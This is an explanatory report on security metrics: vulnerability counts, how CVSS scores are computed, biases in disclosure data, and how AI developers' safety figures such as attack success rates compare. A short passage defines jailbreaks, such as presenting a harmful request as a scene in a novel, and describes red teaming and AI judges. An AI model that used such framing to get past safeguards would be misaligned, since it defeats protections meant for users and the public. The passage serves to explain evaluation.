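# Vulnerability counts, composite risk scores and the safety figures AI developers report

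## What counts and composite scores are meant to measure

A security metric is a number or grade meant to show how exposed a computer system is to attack. Cyber security has relied mostly on two kinds. A count gives the number of known flaws in a product, or of repairs that an organisation has not yet installed. A composite score combines several ratings of one flaw, such as how easy it is to exploit and what an attacker gains, into a single figure, usually from 0 to 10. Companies and government departments have used both for about twenty years to decide what to repair now and what to leave, and researchers have criticised both for much of that time. Companies that build artificial intelligence models now publish safety figures, such as success rates for attacks, and some of these closely resemble the older metrics.

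### One flaw: Log4Shell

Most programs keep a log, a running record of events such as who signed in, what a visitor typed into the search box, and which request failed. Log4j is a free component that writes these records for Java programs, and developers have built it into thousands of other software packages. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the report of a US government inquiry, says that an outside contributor proposed a new feature in July 2013 and Log4j's volunteers accepted it. From then on, if the text being logged contained a certain kind of lookup command, Log4j carried out the command, even when it pointed to a stranger's computer. An attacker needed only to type such a command into a box whose contents ended up in a log. Log4j would then fetch a program from the attacker's server, and the victim's machine would run it.

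A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone violate a system's security policy. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) uses a definition that covers implicit policies as well as explicit ones. An implicit policy might be "strangers may not run programs on our server", which few organisations bother to write down. An exploit is the code or text that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Exploitation is the use of a vulnerability in an actual attack.

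On 24 November 2021, a security engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba emailed a description of the flaw and a demonstration exploit to the Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit behind Log4j. Apache's volunteers wrote a patch, a change to the software that removes the flaw, and had added it to the public source code by 5 December. They were still preparing the release on 9 December, when a Chinese security firm posted a partly redacted picture of an exploit on WeChat. Reports of attacks appeared on Twitter, and Apache rushed out the repaired version the next day. Organisations that could not install it immediately had to rely on a mitigation, a measure such as filtering network traffic that makes a flaw harder to exploit but does not remove it.

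Also on 10 December, Apache published the identifier CVE-2021-44228 for the flaw, which is nicknamed Log4Shell. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public list in which each entry has an identifier, a short description and some references. An entry represents a flaw in a product, however many machines run that product. Security teams were soon searching hundreds of millions of devices for this one CVE, so the number of vulnerabilities that weekend could defensibly be given as either one or hundreds of millions. Log4j's sudden fame led researchers to look for more flaws, and by 28 December they had found enough for four more entries.

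### Severity, likelihood and risk

Severity is how bad a flaw could be in general. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) is a US government catalogue that adds detail to CVE entries. Its analysts gave Log4Shell the maximum severity score, 10.0, because an attack was easy, required no prior access and did not need a victim to click on anything. Likelihood is the chance that somebody exploits the flaw against a given system within a given time. Risk depends on both, and on what the system is worth to its owner.

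Suppose a flaw in a hospital's scheduling system would cost £1 million if an attacker used it, and the chance of this happening within the year is one in a thousand. A lesser flaw in the hospital's website would cost £20,000, with a chance of one in four. The expected losses are £1,000 and £5,000, so the more severe flaw carries the smaller risk, and a manager with time to fix only one should fix the website. Risk also depends on where the vulnerable software is used, but Log4Shell's score was 10.0 both for a company with Log4j on every internet-facing server and for one that did not use Java at all.

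Events only partly matched Log4Shell's severity score of 10.0. Five days after disclosure, Cloudflare, a network company, saw 400 exploitation attempts a second, and December's attacks alone put the flaw on the US cyber agency CISA's list of the most routinely exploited vulnerabilities of 2021. Yet by July 2022 the Cyber Safety Review Board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4Shell, and it had found less exploitation than many experts predicted from the severity. This is weak evidence against the score, because no authoritative record of exploitation existed and defenders had worked extraordinarily hard (one federal department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks). People who patch a flaw because its severity score is high also make the harm less likely.

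The 10.0 came from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS. FIRST, the international association of incident-response teams, maintains the system, and its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 User Guide* has a section headed "CVSS Measures Severity, not Risk". NVD likewise states in *Vulnerability Metrics* that "CVSS is not a measure of risk". The system's base ratings describe properties of a flaw that stay the same over time and from one user to the next. Its temporal ratings cover things that change, such as how mature the available exploit code is, and its environmental ratings cover the circumstances of a particular organisation. NVD supplies only the base ratings, so the number most people see doesn't reflect whether anyone is attacking or where the flawed machine is. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, writes that a security team also needs data on exploitation,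 the exposure of its own machines and the effect on the business.

### Why managers wanted numbers, and which ones they got

The person responsible for an organisation's security wants to compare products before buying, see whether security is improving from quarter to quarter, and know what to fix first.

CVE grew out of an attempt to buy a vulnerability scanner, a program that checks computers for known flaws. Steve Christey of MITRE, a non-profit research company that works for the US government, was shopping for one in the late 1990s. As he recalled in Route Fifty's *CVE* (2009), there was no way to tell whether two scanners tested for the same flaw, and the tools also counted flaws differently. One was said to scan for 400 vulnerabilities and another for only 200, but both looked for about the same number of distinct problems. Christey and a colleague, David Mann, proposed a common list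 at a workshop in January 1999. According to the CVE Program's *History*, the original list had 321 entries and launched publicly that September.

The founders of the CVE list designed it as a dictionary, so that people could establish that they were talking about the same flaw, and not as a measure of anything. But its entries were numbered, so people could count them, and they did. Scanners made counting easy. A program that finds version 2.2.31 of the Apache web server can look up that this version has the flaw CVE-2017-9788 and report a missing patch, and a company can add up such reports and present the total at a monthly meeting. Regulation also encouraged counting. When US government rules require agencies to patch all "known" vulnerabilities, Spring and colleagues note, people usually take "known" to mean listed in the NVD, which accepts only flaws with a CVE identifier. Wrongly set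 file permissions, which can also let an attacker in, commonly get no identifier and so are not counted.

CVE had more than 38,000 entries on its tenth birthday and about 140,000 by August 2020. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, gives 48,150 new ones for the whole of 2025 and two tallies for 2026: the security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 on 13 November, and the website CVE.ICU had 97,664 the following morning. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of what the company is seeing to people searching code with AI tools. (The two tallies of one year's entries, a day apart, differ by some 2,500.)

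CVSS grew largely out of a wish to set priorities and have something to show the board. Software vendors and security firms used to rate flaws on their own scales. In October 2004, a working group that advised the US government set out a common scheme in *The Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, a National Infrastructure Advisory Council (NIAC) paper. Gerhard Eschelbeck of the security firm Qualys, who helped create the system, said in SC Media's *Vulnerabilities to be ranked by NIAC group* that a rating from one to ten, with ten as "the highest risk", was easy to understand, and that a manager could "present the statistics in a trend fashion to the board".

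CVSS reached the public in 2005. That September Cisco, which helped design it, promoted it as a standard language for measuring vulnerabilities and "prioritizing responses". Government Technology, a magazine for US public officials, described a "composite score" that represented the "overall risk" of a flaw. FIRST, which maintains CVSS, now claims only that the score measures severity. People who read a CVSS score as a measure of risk are making a mistake, but the launch publicity encouraged it.

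Work on a replacement had begun in April 2005, five months before that publicity. Reid, Mell and Scarfone (2007) acknowledge in *CVSS-SIG Version 2 History* that the first design had not gone through broad peer review. Users also reported significant problems with it. Gueye and Mell (2021), in *A Historical and Statistical Study of the Software Vulnerability Landscape*, date version 2 to 2007, version 3 to 2015 and minor revision 3.1 to 2019. Version 4.0 came out in 2023. Every version turns verbal ratings, such as "low" or "high" for the complexity of an attack, into a final number. Versions up to 3.1 use a formula, while 4.0 mainly looks up the combination of ratings in a table of scores based on experts' rankings.

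The payment card industry adopted CVSS version 2 in its security standard in September 2007. According to FIRST, a merchant that processes credit cards must show that none of its computers has a flaw scoring 4.0 or more.

For years NVD's analysts tried to describe and score every CVE. NIST, the US standards agency that runs the database, stopped trying in April 2026 (NIST, 2026). Submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and the analysts could not keep up even in a record year when they processed nearly 42,000 entries. NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the organisation that submitted the CVE had already supplied one. Some of those organisations make the flawed software themselves (Apache issues the CVE identifiers for its own products), so an entry's only score may now come from the software's maker.

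### Validity, reliability and ordinal scales

Validity is the degree to which a measurement reflects what people say it measures. Reliability is the degree to which repeating the measurement, or having someone else do it, gives the same result. If two visitors count the books in a house, their totals will be almost identical, so the count is reliable. But however carefully they count, the total is a doubtful measure of how much the owner reads, since some people buy books they never open and others use the library.

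Essay marks tend to have the opposite problem, poor reliability. Two teachers who can both recognize good writing may still give the same essay 12 and 16 out of 20, so a single mark isn't very dependable. Poor reliability also limits validity, because if two analysts score the same flaw 5 and 9, at least one of them is wrong.

A score is valid for a particular use, so the same number can be a fair measure of severity and a bad measure of risk. Validity can also vary from case to case within one scoring system. When a vendor announces a flaw but withholds the details, NVD analysts assume the worst, and they give a flaw 10.0 if the vendor discloses nothing about it. This is a sensible precaution, but it gives a flaw whose severity is unknown the same score as Log4Shell, which was well understood and very dangerous.

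An ordinal scale shows the order of things but not the distances between them. If a menu marks dishes with one, two or three chillies, a diner can tell that three is hotter than two, but not by how much, and can't assume that a one-chilli starter and a three-chilli curry average out to two chillies. The CVSS severity bands are also ordinal: low up to 3.9, medium from 4.0, high from 7.0 and critical from 9.0. Version 2 had no critical band, and its "high" ran up to 10.0, so the same word covers different ranges in different versions. The scores behind the bands look like more than a ranking because they have a decimal point. But that doesn't justify treating 8.0 as twice as bad as 4.0, or five flaws at 2.0 as equal to one Log4Shell, which scored 10.0. Someone would first have to show that equal steps on the scale correspond to equal steps in harm.

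### The figures AI developers publish

An AI product is partly ordinary software, and the existing system can handle that part. Spring and colleagues give the example of CVE-2018-10055, a flaw in TensorFlow, a widely used library for building AI models. The model's behaviour, however, comes from training on data, so there is often no faulty line of code to identify. The worry is also more that the model will help someone do harm, or do harm in the course of its own work, than that an intruder will take over the machine.

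When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a document that reports the model's safety and capability tests. Many of the safety figures come from red teaming, in which people or other AI models look for weaknesses by trying to make the model misbehave. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as those for instructions to make a poison. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past such safeguards, perhaps by presenting the request as a scene in a novel. A judge then decides whether the model's answer counts as a failure. The judge may be a person, but when there are thousands of answers to read, it is often a program, commonly another AI model.

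The attack success rate is the share of harmful goals that the judge decides the red team achieved. If testers pursue 200 harmful goals and the judge finds that they achieved 14, the rate is 7%. The rate depends on the choice of goals, the number of tries for each and the judge's instructions, and the model's developer often sets all three.

Other figures concern what a model can do. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as being able to give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. Whether a model has reached it depends partly on elicitation, the prompting, tools and effort that testers use to draw out its abilities, because poor elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. As with the card industry's cutoff of 4.0, what people must do depends on which side of the threshold the result falls. In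 2026 the AI developer Anthropic and several partners drafted a five-level severity scale for jailbreaks, which resembles CVSS more closely than a capability threshold does.

Security teams have had a quarter of a century to learn how their metrics fail, while AI developers have had only a few years. Some of the failures in security metrics arose from circumstances that AI developers share, such as suppliers grading their own products and counts that rise when people search harder. Others may depend on the nature of software vulnerabilities, which are separate flaws, most of them with a definite place in the code and a patch that removes them. By contrast, nobody has a finite list of the ways to talk a model into misbehaving. Which of the failures in security metrics should we expect to find in AI safety figures?

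## Disclosure records: why counts of vulnerabilities and missing patches mislead

The number of CVE entries for a product depends partly on how many flaws it contains, but also on who has searched it, how hard they searched, what they chose to publish, and how the list's maintainers decide what counts as a separate flaw. A long record can mean that a product is badly written or that many capable people have examined it, and nobody can tell which from the total alone.

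### From a researcher's desk to a database

*Buying Into the Bias* (Christey and Martin, 2013) describes the steps between a researcher's choice of target and a new database entry, and names four biases that enter along the way: selection, publication, abstraction and measurement. Steve Christey worked at CVE and Brian Martin at the Open Sourced Vulnerability Database (OSVDB), and both were tired of seeing people misuse their data.

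Suppose a researcher picks a free program for running online shops because she knows its programming language. She looks mainly for SQL injection, a kind of flaw she is good at finding, in which a program passes a visitor's text to its database unchecked and the database runs any commands in the text. Her choice of software and methods introduces selection bias by limiting which flaws she can find. She finds twelve, each in a different script, but publishes only nine because she never gets round to writing up the rest, which introduces publication bias.

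Under the two databases' 2006 rules, CVE's editors combine the nine flaws into one entry because they are the same type of flaw in the same product, while OSVDB's editors create nine entries, one for each script. Christey and Martin coined the term abstraction bias for such differences. The researcher also forgot to mention that some of the attacks require an administrator's password, so analysts rate those flaws as more severe than they are. This is measurement bias, which covers mistakes in verifying, analysing and cataloguing a flaw. The original twelve flaws end up as one entry in CVE and nine in OSVDB.

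A single researcher can skew the vulnerability statistics for the whole industry. In August 2008, one researcher using crude but effective methods caused a spike in reported symlink flaws that stood out from ten years of data. A symlink is a file that points to another file, and an attacker who plants one where a careless program is about to write may cause the program to overwrite something important. Someone who saw only the chart might have concluded that programmers had become worse at handling files. Christey (2006) recalled an earlier example in *Open Letter on the Interpretation of "Vulnerability Statistics"*, in which people thought browser flaws were peculiar to Internet Explorer until researchers started looking at other browsers.

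Publication decisions can also lower a count. Christey and Martin mention a prominent researcher who had published many flaws in SCADA systems, which control industrial equipment such as pumps and power lines. After starting a business, the researcher began keeping the details private as a competitive advantage. Christey and Martin expected articles later that year about the number of SCADA flaws that would probably not mention this change. In his 2006 letter, Christey describes a vendor that hires an auditor and patches everything the auditor finds without announcing any of it. Such a vendor has safer software and a shorter public record than a competitor that publishes advisories for even trivial flaws.

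Vulnerability counts depend heavily on the database used. After a few hours' checking, Christey estimated that OSVDB would have about 50% more records than CVE for the same underlying flaws. A journalist who used OSVDB one year and CVE the next could report that vulnerabilities had fallen by a third when the number of flaws had not changed. Staying with one database is safer, but its editors may change their rules.

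The count for a past year also keeps changing. In *Vulnerability Counts Are a Moving Target*, Martin describes the monthly tally that he kept for a commercial database, VulnDB. By January 2013 its staff had found 8,822 flaws disclosed during 2012, 12% more than the 7,911 they had for 2011. Nearly eight years later their figure for 2012 was 10,856, because they had gone on digging through old changelogs and bug trackers. Measured against the original 2011 figure, the rise is now 37%, but they had been adding flaws to 2011 as well. (Martin gives the two rises as about 10% and 28%, apparently because he divided by the later year's total.)

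### Search effort

Suppose product A contains 200 flaws, of which researchers have found 5%, and product B contains 40, of which they have found half. The public record lists 10 flaws for A and 20 for B. A buyer who relies on these counts will choose A, even though it has five times as many flaws. If both vendors patch every flaw on the record, A still has 190 flaws and B has 20.

The number of reported flaws equals the number that exist multiplied by the share that people have found, so estimating the total from reports requires knowing that share. Meneely (2025), who has spent a career studying the NVD, reports in *Stop Using Vulnerability Counts to Measure Software Security* never having seen a solid way to estimate how many vulnerabilities a system really has.

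Search effort differs enough between products to affect their vulnerability counts. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) analysed a decade of vulnerabilities in open and closed source software. They concluded that factors outside the software affect the rate of discovery much more than its intrinsic properties, such as quality. In *Software Security Economics*, Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla's software and 21 for Tomcat, a program that runs Java web applications. For both, the number of people contributing security fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. This could be because the number of fixes was limited by how many people were available to write them, or because a wave of reports drew in more people.

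Software engineers usually adjust for program size by calculating the number of flaws per thousand or per million lines of code. This corrects for large programs having more room for mistakes, but not for differences in search effort. In OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers care unusually strongly about security, the code added in version 2.4 had 33 reported flaws per million lines, against 8.6 for the code already in version 2.3. Version 2.4 had introduced software for encryption and for exchanging secret keys. Ozment and Schechter, whose 2006 study *Milk or Wine* produced these figures, suggest that vulnerability hunters may have given this software special attention.

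The same doubt applies to comparisons between products. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, found a vulnerability density almost ten times as high in the Firefox web browser as in OpenBSD and inferred that Firefox is more vulnerable. They may be right, but they also note that Firefox has a much larger developer community and a mature bug-tracking system, both of which would help people find a larger share of its flaws.

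### Missing patches

A company counting missing patches on its own machines doesn't have to worry about which researcher published what, because its scanner checks each machine against the same list. But the count leaves out missing patches on any machine the scanner can't reach.

Suppose a firm has 1,000 machines, each missing four patches. Its scanner covers 70% of the machines and finds 2,800 missing patches. The security team then tracks down forgotten laptops and servers, which raises coverage to 95% and the count to 3,800. The count has risen by 36%, although the firm is exactly as exposed as before and its managers know more about the exposure. If the team had instead lost contact with some machines, the count would have fallen.

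Dividing by the number of machines scanned fixes this example, since the average is four missing patches per machine in both reports, but only because the previously unscanned machines were in the same condition as the others. A machine that has dropped out of the inventory has probably dropped out of the patching schedule too. If the 250 newly scanned machines were each missing twelve patches, the average would rise from 4.0 to 6.1, again without any change in the firm's exposure. A team should therefore report its coverage beside the count, and report the first scan of any new group of machines separately.

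The choice of unit also affects the total. If a monthly update repairs thirty flaws, a machine without it is recorded as having one missing patch or thirty open vulnerabilities, depending on the scanner's settings. A missing patch on the payroll server adds as much to the total as one on the lobby screen. A team that has to halve its total by Friday will start with the machines that are easiest to patch, which are seldom the ones an attacker would most like to reach.

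### When a repair counts as a failure

Meneely's main complaint is that people read a long list of fixed vulnerabilities as a sign of bad software, when most entries in a public database record flaws that the developers have repaired. Meneely asks the reader to choose between two aeroplanes after a short talk with each one's mechanic. The first mechanic wears a suit, describes a 1,000-point checklist and has found no problems. The second arrives late in a stained T-shirt, with ten years of notes on every fault she fixed, how she found it and what her team did to stop it happening again. Most people would fly on the second mechanic's plane, even though it looks worse by a count of faults.

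Meneely points out that a caught mouse is similarly ambiguous. It shows that the house had at least one mouse and that the trap works. An empty trap may mean that there are no mice or that the bait is wrong.

If managers treat each admitted mistake as a mark against the team, developers have a reason to stop admitting them. Meneely ran workshops in which professional engineers studied the history of real flaws, and asked one of them what it would have taken for the Tomcat team to find a particular flaw themselves. The developer replied, in Meneely's paraphrase, that somebody would have had to go beyond a never-ending task list, persuade colleagues that the problem was real, and then persuade management to pay for a new release. He couldn't imagine anyone in his own organisation doing so. A count of fixes penalises exactly this kind of work. (An AI developer that publishes its own models'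 misbehaviour runs a similar risk if readers simply count the incidents.)

Meneely proposes to measure vulnerability recidivism, meaning the extent to which a project repeats its mistakes:

type recidivism = reported vulnerabilities of a type already reported in that project ÷ all reported vulnerabilities

If six of a project's ten reports were of a type already reported there, its type recidivism is 60%. A team will score badly if it patches one integer overflow after another without reviewing how its program handles large numbers, and well if it finds many different kinds of flaw and redesigns the program so that each kind can't recur. Similar ratios can show how often flaws recur in the same module or in code by the same author. Because the number of reports is the denominator, a project with no reports gets no score, whereas a simple count would make it look perfect.

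Asking a development team about this ratio is better than asking how many flaws it fixed, but the ratio still depends on who is searching. The symlink researcher of 2008 would have raised the type recidivism of any project where they found several flaws. The ratio also tends to rise as a project ages, because fewer types remain unreported. It also depends on how finely one divides the types, which is another case of abstraction bias. The version that tracks authors seems hard to reconcile with Meneely's wish for a place where developers can safely admit mistakes. The article is an opinion piece and does not test whether projects with low recidivism suffer fewer successful attacks.

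### What counts are good for

One argument for counts is that they take little work to produce and anyone can check them. A customer can repeat a database query and either get the vendor's figure or find out why the result differs, but can hardly check a vendor's assurance that its security culture has matured.

Counts may also have some predictive value. Security researchers debated this on the Bugtraq mailing list in March 2006. Christey (2006), in *On product vulnerability history and vulnerability complexity*, argued that a long history of bugs does not show how secure a product is now compared with others. He preferred to ask who had audited the product, how extensively, and how complex the remaining flaws were. Recent flaws in Sendmail, a mail program notorious for its security holes, were complex and far from obvious, which suggested that the easy ones were gone. Cowan (2006), in *Re: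 On product vulnerability history and vulnerability complexity*, replied that past performance is often one of the best predictors available. In Cowan's view, a product's security changes only in response to an outside influence, such as a new maintainer or a developer learning about security, and even then gradually.

Cowan's argument is reasonable for one product over a few years, provided that the search for flaws stays about the same. Suppose a company has the same testers examine its product for the same ten days every spring with the same tools, and they find 30 new flaws the first year, 22 the next and 15 the year after. That is decent evidence of improvement, but it would be much weaker if the company had switched to cheaper testers after the first year. Counts are also good measures of workload, because a team that receives 400 reports a month needs enough people to read them, however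 secure the software is. In *Measuring vs. Modeling*, Geer and Roytman (2013) reject CVE as an index of the state of security but accept it as a baseline for checking how much a security tool covers.

### Does fixing flaws shrink the pool?

If people keep finding and fixing flaws in a program without introducing new ones, it should eventually have few left. A falling rate of discovery would then be a sign of improving security.

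Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, presented a sceptical analysis at a workshop in 2004 and published it as an article in 2005. It starts with a researcher who has found a flaw that nobody else knows about. If she tells the vendor, the vendor announces a patch, attackers learn of the flaw from the announcement, and they break into machines whose owners are slow to install the patch. Call the cost of these break-ins C_pub. If she keeps quiet, the flaw does no harm unless an attacker rediscovers it. The attacker then exploits it secretly for a while, at a cost C_priv, until it becomes public anyway and C_pub follows. With p_r as the probability of rediscovery, telling the vendor reduces the expected cost of break-ins only if

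p_r × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If the secret attacks cost a quarter as much as the public ones, p_r has to be above 80%.

Someone else will probably find the same flaw if a program has few flaws and people are working through them steadily, but probably not if it has an enormous number. The simplest model assumes that people are equally likely to find any of the remaining flaws next, so the rate of discovery is proportional to the number left. The expected rate at time t after release is then N·b·e^(−bt), where N is the number of flaws at release and b reflects how quickly people find them. Fitting this curve to the dates of discovery gives an estimate of N. If the rate isn't falling, there is no finite estimate, and the number of flaws is unlimited for practical purposes.

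Rescorla took the dates from ICAT, the database that later became the NVD, and fitted straight lines and exponential curves to the quarterly discoveries in four programs: Windows NT 4.0 (111 flaws), Solaris 2.5.1 (106), Red Hat Linux 7.0 (51) and FreeBSD 4.0 (39). None of the fits showed a statistically significant decline, and the Windows data were so irregular that the exponential fit failed. Rescorla also grouped flaws by the year they first appeared in a released program, from 1997 to 2000. Only the 1999 group showed a clear decline on both fits.

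This doesn't show that the pool stays the same size, and Rescorla claims only that the data can't exclude a constant rate. Three of the four straight lines sloped downwards, each with a p-value of about 0.17, and a few dozen flaws may be too few to reveal a slow decline. ICAT didn't record when a flaw entered the code, so Rescorla used the release date of the earliest version listed as affected. People who report flaws often test only recent versions, which makes many flaws look younger than they are. Rescorla expected this error to exaggerate any depletion. If so, the failure to find depletion is stronger evidence against it.

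Ozment and Schechter responded by dating flaws more accurately. They chose OpenBSD partly because every change to its source code is public. They started with version 2.3, released in May 1998, because the developers had repaired numerous flaws without reporting them before version 2.2, which made the earlier record useless. They merged OpenBSD's own security page with four public databases, then read through old versions of the code by hand to find when each flaw had entered. Their data set contained 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years, of which 87 were "foundational", meaning already present in version 2.3.

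People reported 58 foundational flaws in the first half of the period and 28 in the second, which add up to one short of the total. The 95% confidence intervals, 43.1 to 72.9 and 17.6 to 38.4, do not overlap. A separate trend test showed a significant decline by the end of the sixth year. Ozment and Schechter also tried seven models of how programs become more reliable, and one fitted acceptably. They used it to estimate that people had found 67.6% of the foundational flaws, and that the expected rate of discovery had fallen from one every 20 days to one every 42. If the estimate is right, about 40 flaws from 1998 or earlier were still there in late 2005.

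The decline was slow. People took at least 2.6 years to report half of the foundational flaws, and the true figure may be higher because nobody knows how many remained. Ozment's earlier paper, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, had estimated a faster depletion that began sooner, but Ozment added a note telling readers to use the later figures. Shi and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 2020, with 263 flaws, and added 1,630 from Firefox between 2011 and 2020. They found that both products had become less vulnerable over time, although today's developers were not necessarily writing more secure code.

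Ozment and Schechter are probably right about OpenBSD, because they knew when its flaws had entered the code. But they chose it as a favourable case, reasoning that if OpenBSD showed no improvement, less careful projects presumably wouldn't either. Its improvement therefore doesn't imply that other projects improve too. They also couldn't measure search effort, because vulnerability reports don't record how many people looked, for how long or with what skill. Some of the fall from 58 to 28 may have come from people losing interest in searching old code. Ozment (2007), in *Vulnerability Discovery & Software Security*, later found that some discoveries in OpenBSD depended on one another, contrary to what such models assume, and warned that a new kind of flaw or a new tool for finding flaws could quickly make any estimate obsolete.

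### The surge of 2026

AI models turned out to be such a tool, and VulnCheck attributes most of the jump past 100,000 CVEs in 2026 to them. According to Zero Day Clock, a public website that tracks exploitation, another reason is that the CVE Program now allows more organisations to issue identifiers. The count could rise for both reasons without software having become any worse, and software will improve if vendors fix the newly discovered vulnerabilities.

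According to VulnCheck figures reported by Cornelißen, attackers exploit a steady 1.4% or so of vulnerabilities. Even at a constant share, the number of exploited flaws rises with the total, since 1.4% of the 48,150 CVEs of 2025 is about 670 and 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400. Other evidence suggests a smaller rise. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) reports 324 additions to the US cyber agency CISA's list of exploited flaws by 27 November, against 224 in 2025, an increase of 45%. The two measures differ in scope because CISA's additions can include flaws from earlier years. Attackers have also had little time to use flaws published in October. Zero Day Clock shows the numbers of published and exploited flaws side by side but doesn't calculate a ratio, because wider rights to issue identifiers inflate only the number published.

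The most detailed record of AI-found flaws comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026. Partner organisations use Anthropic's Mythos model to look for vulnerabilities in critical software, while Anthropic reports flaws to open-source projects and publishes a dashboard and a ledger of that open-source work (Anthropic, 2026). The record has a publication bias because it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and quietly patch in their own products.

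In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity sets the ledger's 37,966 findings against 217 marked as fixed and calls this a "staggering failure". Between 8 September and 2 November, Garrity notes, Anthropic added 11,813 findings and only 15 fixes. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked these numbers against the dashboard and found them accurate but open to a different reading. Anthropic's total for flaws that maintainers (the people, often volunteers, who look after an open-source project) have patched is 629, of which the 217 are only a part. The 37,966 are "candidates", which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability before anyone has checked it. Someone who wants to know what share of the flaws has been dealt with can therefore choose between several answers:

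| Counted as fixed | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 217 marked "fixed" in the ledger | 37,966 unchecked candidates | 0.6% |
| 217 marked "fixed" in the ledger | 7,349 entries in the ledger | 3.0% |
| 629 patched by maintainers | 5,087 reported to maintainers | 12.4% |

The last figure is the fairest measure of how maintainers have responded, because they can hardly fix a flaw that nobody has told them about. It has risen since May, when maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%, according to the dashboard text copied to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). Even this measure understates the share of flaws they will eventually patch, because patches take time. When Anthropic sends reports faster, the share falls even if maintainers work at the same pace.

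The duplicate counts show abstraction bias. Anthropic defines a duplicate in its ledger as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of its own findings. Garrity counted 2 duplicates in September and 1,670 in November, and takes the increase as confirmation of an earlier warning that other people would find and fix flaws while Anthropic's reports waited, but Anthropic's definition doesn't cover other people's discoveries. In November the company stopped counting duplicates toward its totals for reported and acknowledged flaws, and both totals went down.

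Anthropic's dashboard gives a "true positive rate" of 94.2%, but this covers only the 6,376 findings that outside security firms had reviewed, about 17% of the candidates. The rate is the share of those findings that the firms confirmed as real, including bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. It can't be assumed to hold for the 3,225 findings that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers without the firms' check, and the quality of those may be much lower. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, confirmed six as low in severity and not yet assessed the other nine.

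VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Anthropic sells models, so both have a commercial interest in these figures. VulnCheck found 442 CVEs for which Anthropic deserves credit, about 0.5% of the year's total, and knew of attackers exploiting two of them. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable sign of impact than the number of confirmed flaws, though a slow one, and warns that users may not have installed the patches.

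## Studies of raters and formulas: how CVSS is built and how consistently it is assigned

A count gives Log4Shell the same weight as a bug that reveals which version of a program a server runs. A severity score should distinguish the two. To produce a CVSS score, an analyst chooses one word for each of eight properties of a flaw, and a formula turns those words into a number. The score can go wrong if analysts choose different words for the same flaw or if the formula combines the words badly.

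### From eight words to a score

Most of the research concerns CVSS version 3. Four of its ratings describe how hard the attack is. Three describe what the victim loses: confidentiality (the attacker reads data), integrity (the attacker changes data) and availability (the attacker stops the system from working). The last rating, scope, describes whether the attack can do damage beyond the security authority of the flawed component, for example when an intruder breaks out of a virtual machine into the computer that runs it.

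Every word except those for scope stands for a number. Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, list these weights:

| Rating | Words and weights |
|---|---|
| Attack vector | network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
| Attack complexity | low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required | none 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
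| User interaction | none 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Confidentiality (C), integrity (I), availability (A) | for each: high 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

If the scope is unchanged, the calculation in NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* runs as follows:

loss = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

impact = 6.42 × loss

exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

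base score = impact + exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place

A flaw with no impact scores 0, and no score can exceed 10.

Of the 73,446 flaws in NVD that had version 3.1 scores in January 2021, 9,979 shared the most common combination of ratings: anyone on the internet can exploit them at will, without an account or a victim's help, and gain full control. For these flaws, the loss is 1 − 0.44³, or 0.915, so the impact is 5.87. The exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89. The two add up to 9.76, which rounds up to a score of 9.8.

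If the attacker can read data but can't change it or stop the system, exploitability stays the same, but the impact falls to 3.60 and the score to 7.5. This is the score of Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that let strangers read passwords and secret keys from a server's memory. Each further kind of loss adds less to the score. If Heartbleed had also let attackers change any data, it would have scored 9.1, an increase of 1.6 points. Letting them stop the system as well would have added only 0.7.

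A changed scope brings in a different formula:

impact = 7.52 × (loss − 0.029) − 3.25 × (loss − 0.02)¹⁵

If a flaw's scope is rated as changed, CVSS multiplies the sum of impact and exploitability by 1.08 and raises the weights for low and high privileges to 0.68 and 0.5. A flaw that can be exploited over the network to gain full control then scores 10.73, which the cap reduces to 10.0. The maximum with an unchanged scope is 9.8, so Log4Shell scored 10.0 only because an analyst decided that the scope had changed.

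CVSS always rounds scores up to one decimal place, so 4.02 becomes 4.1. Version 3.1 defines the rounding more precisely than 3.0 did because tiny errors in computer arithmetic could give different scores in different programs, according to INCIBE's *Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities*. A program that stored 3.9 as 3.9000000001 might round it up to 4.0, a score high enough to fail a merchant under the payment card rule.

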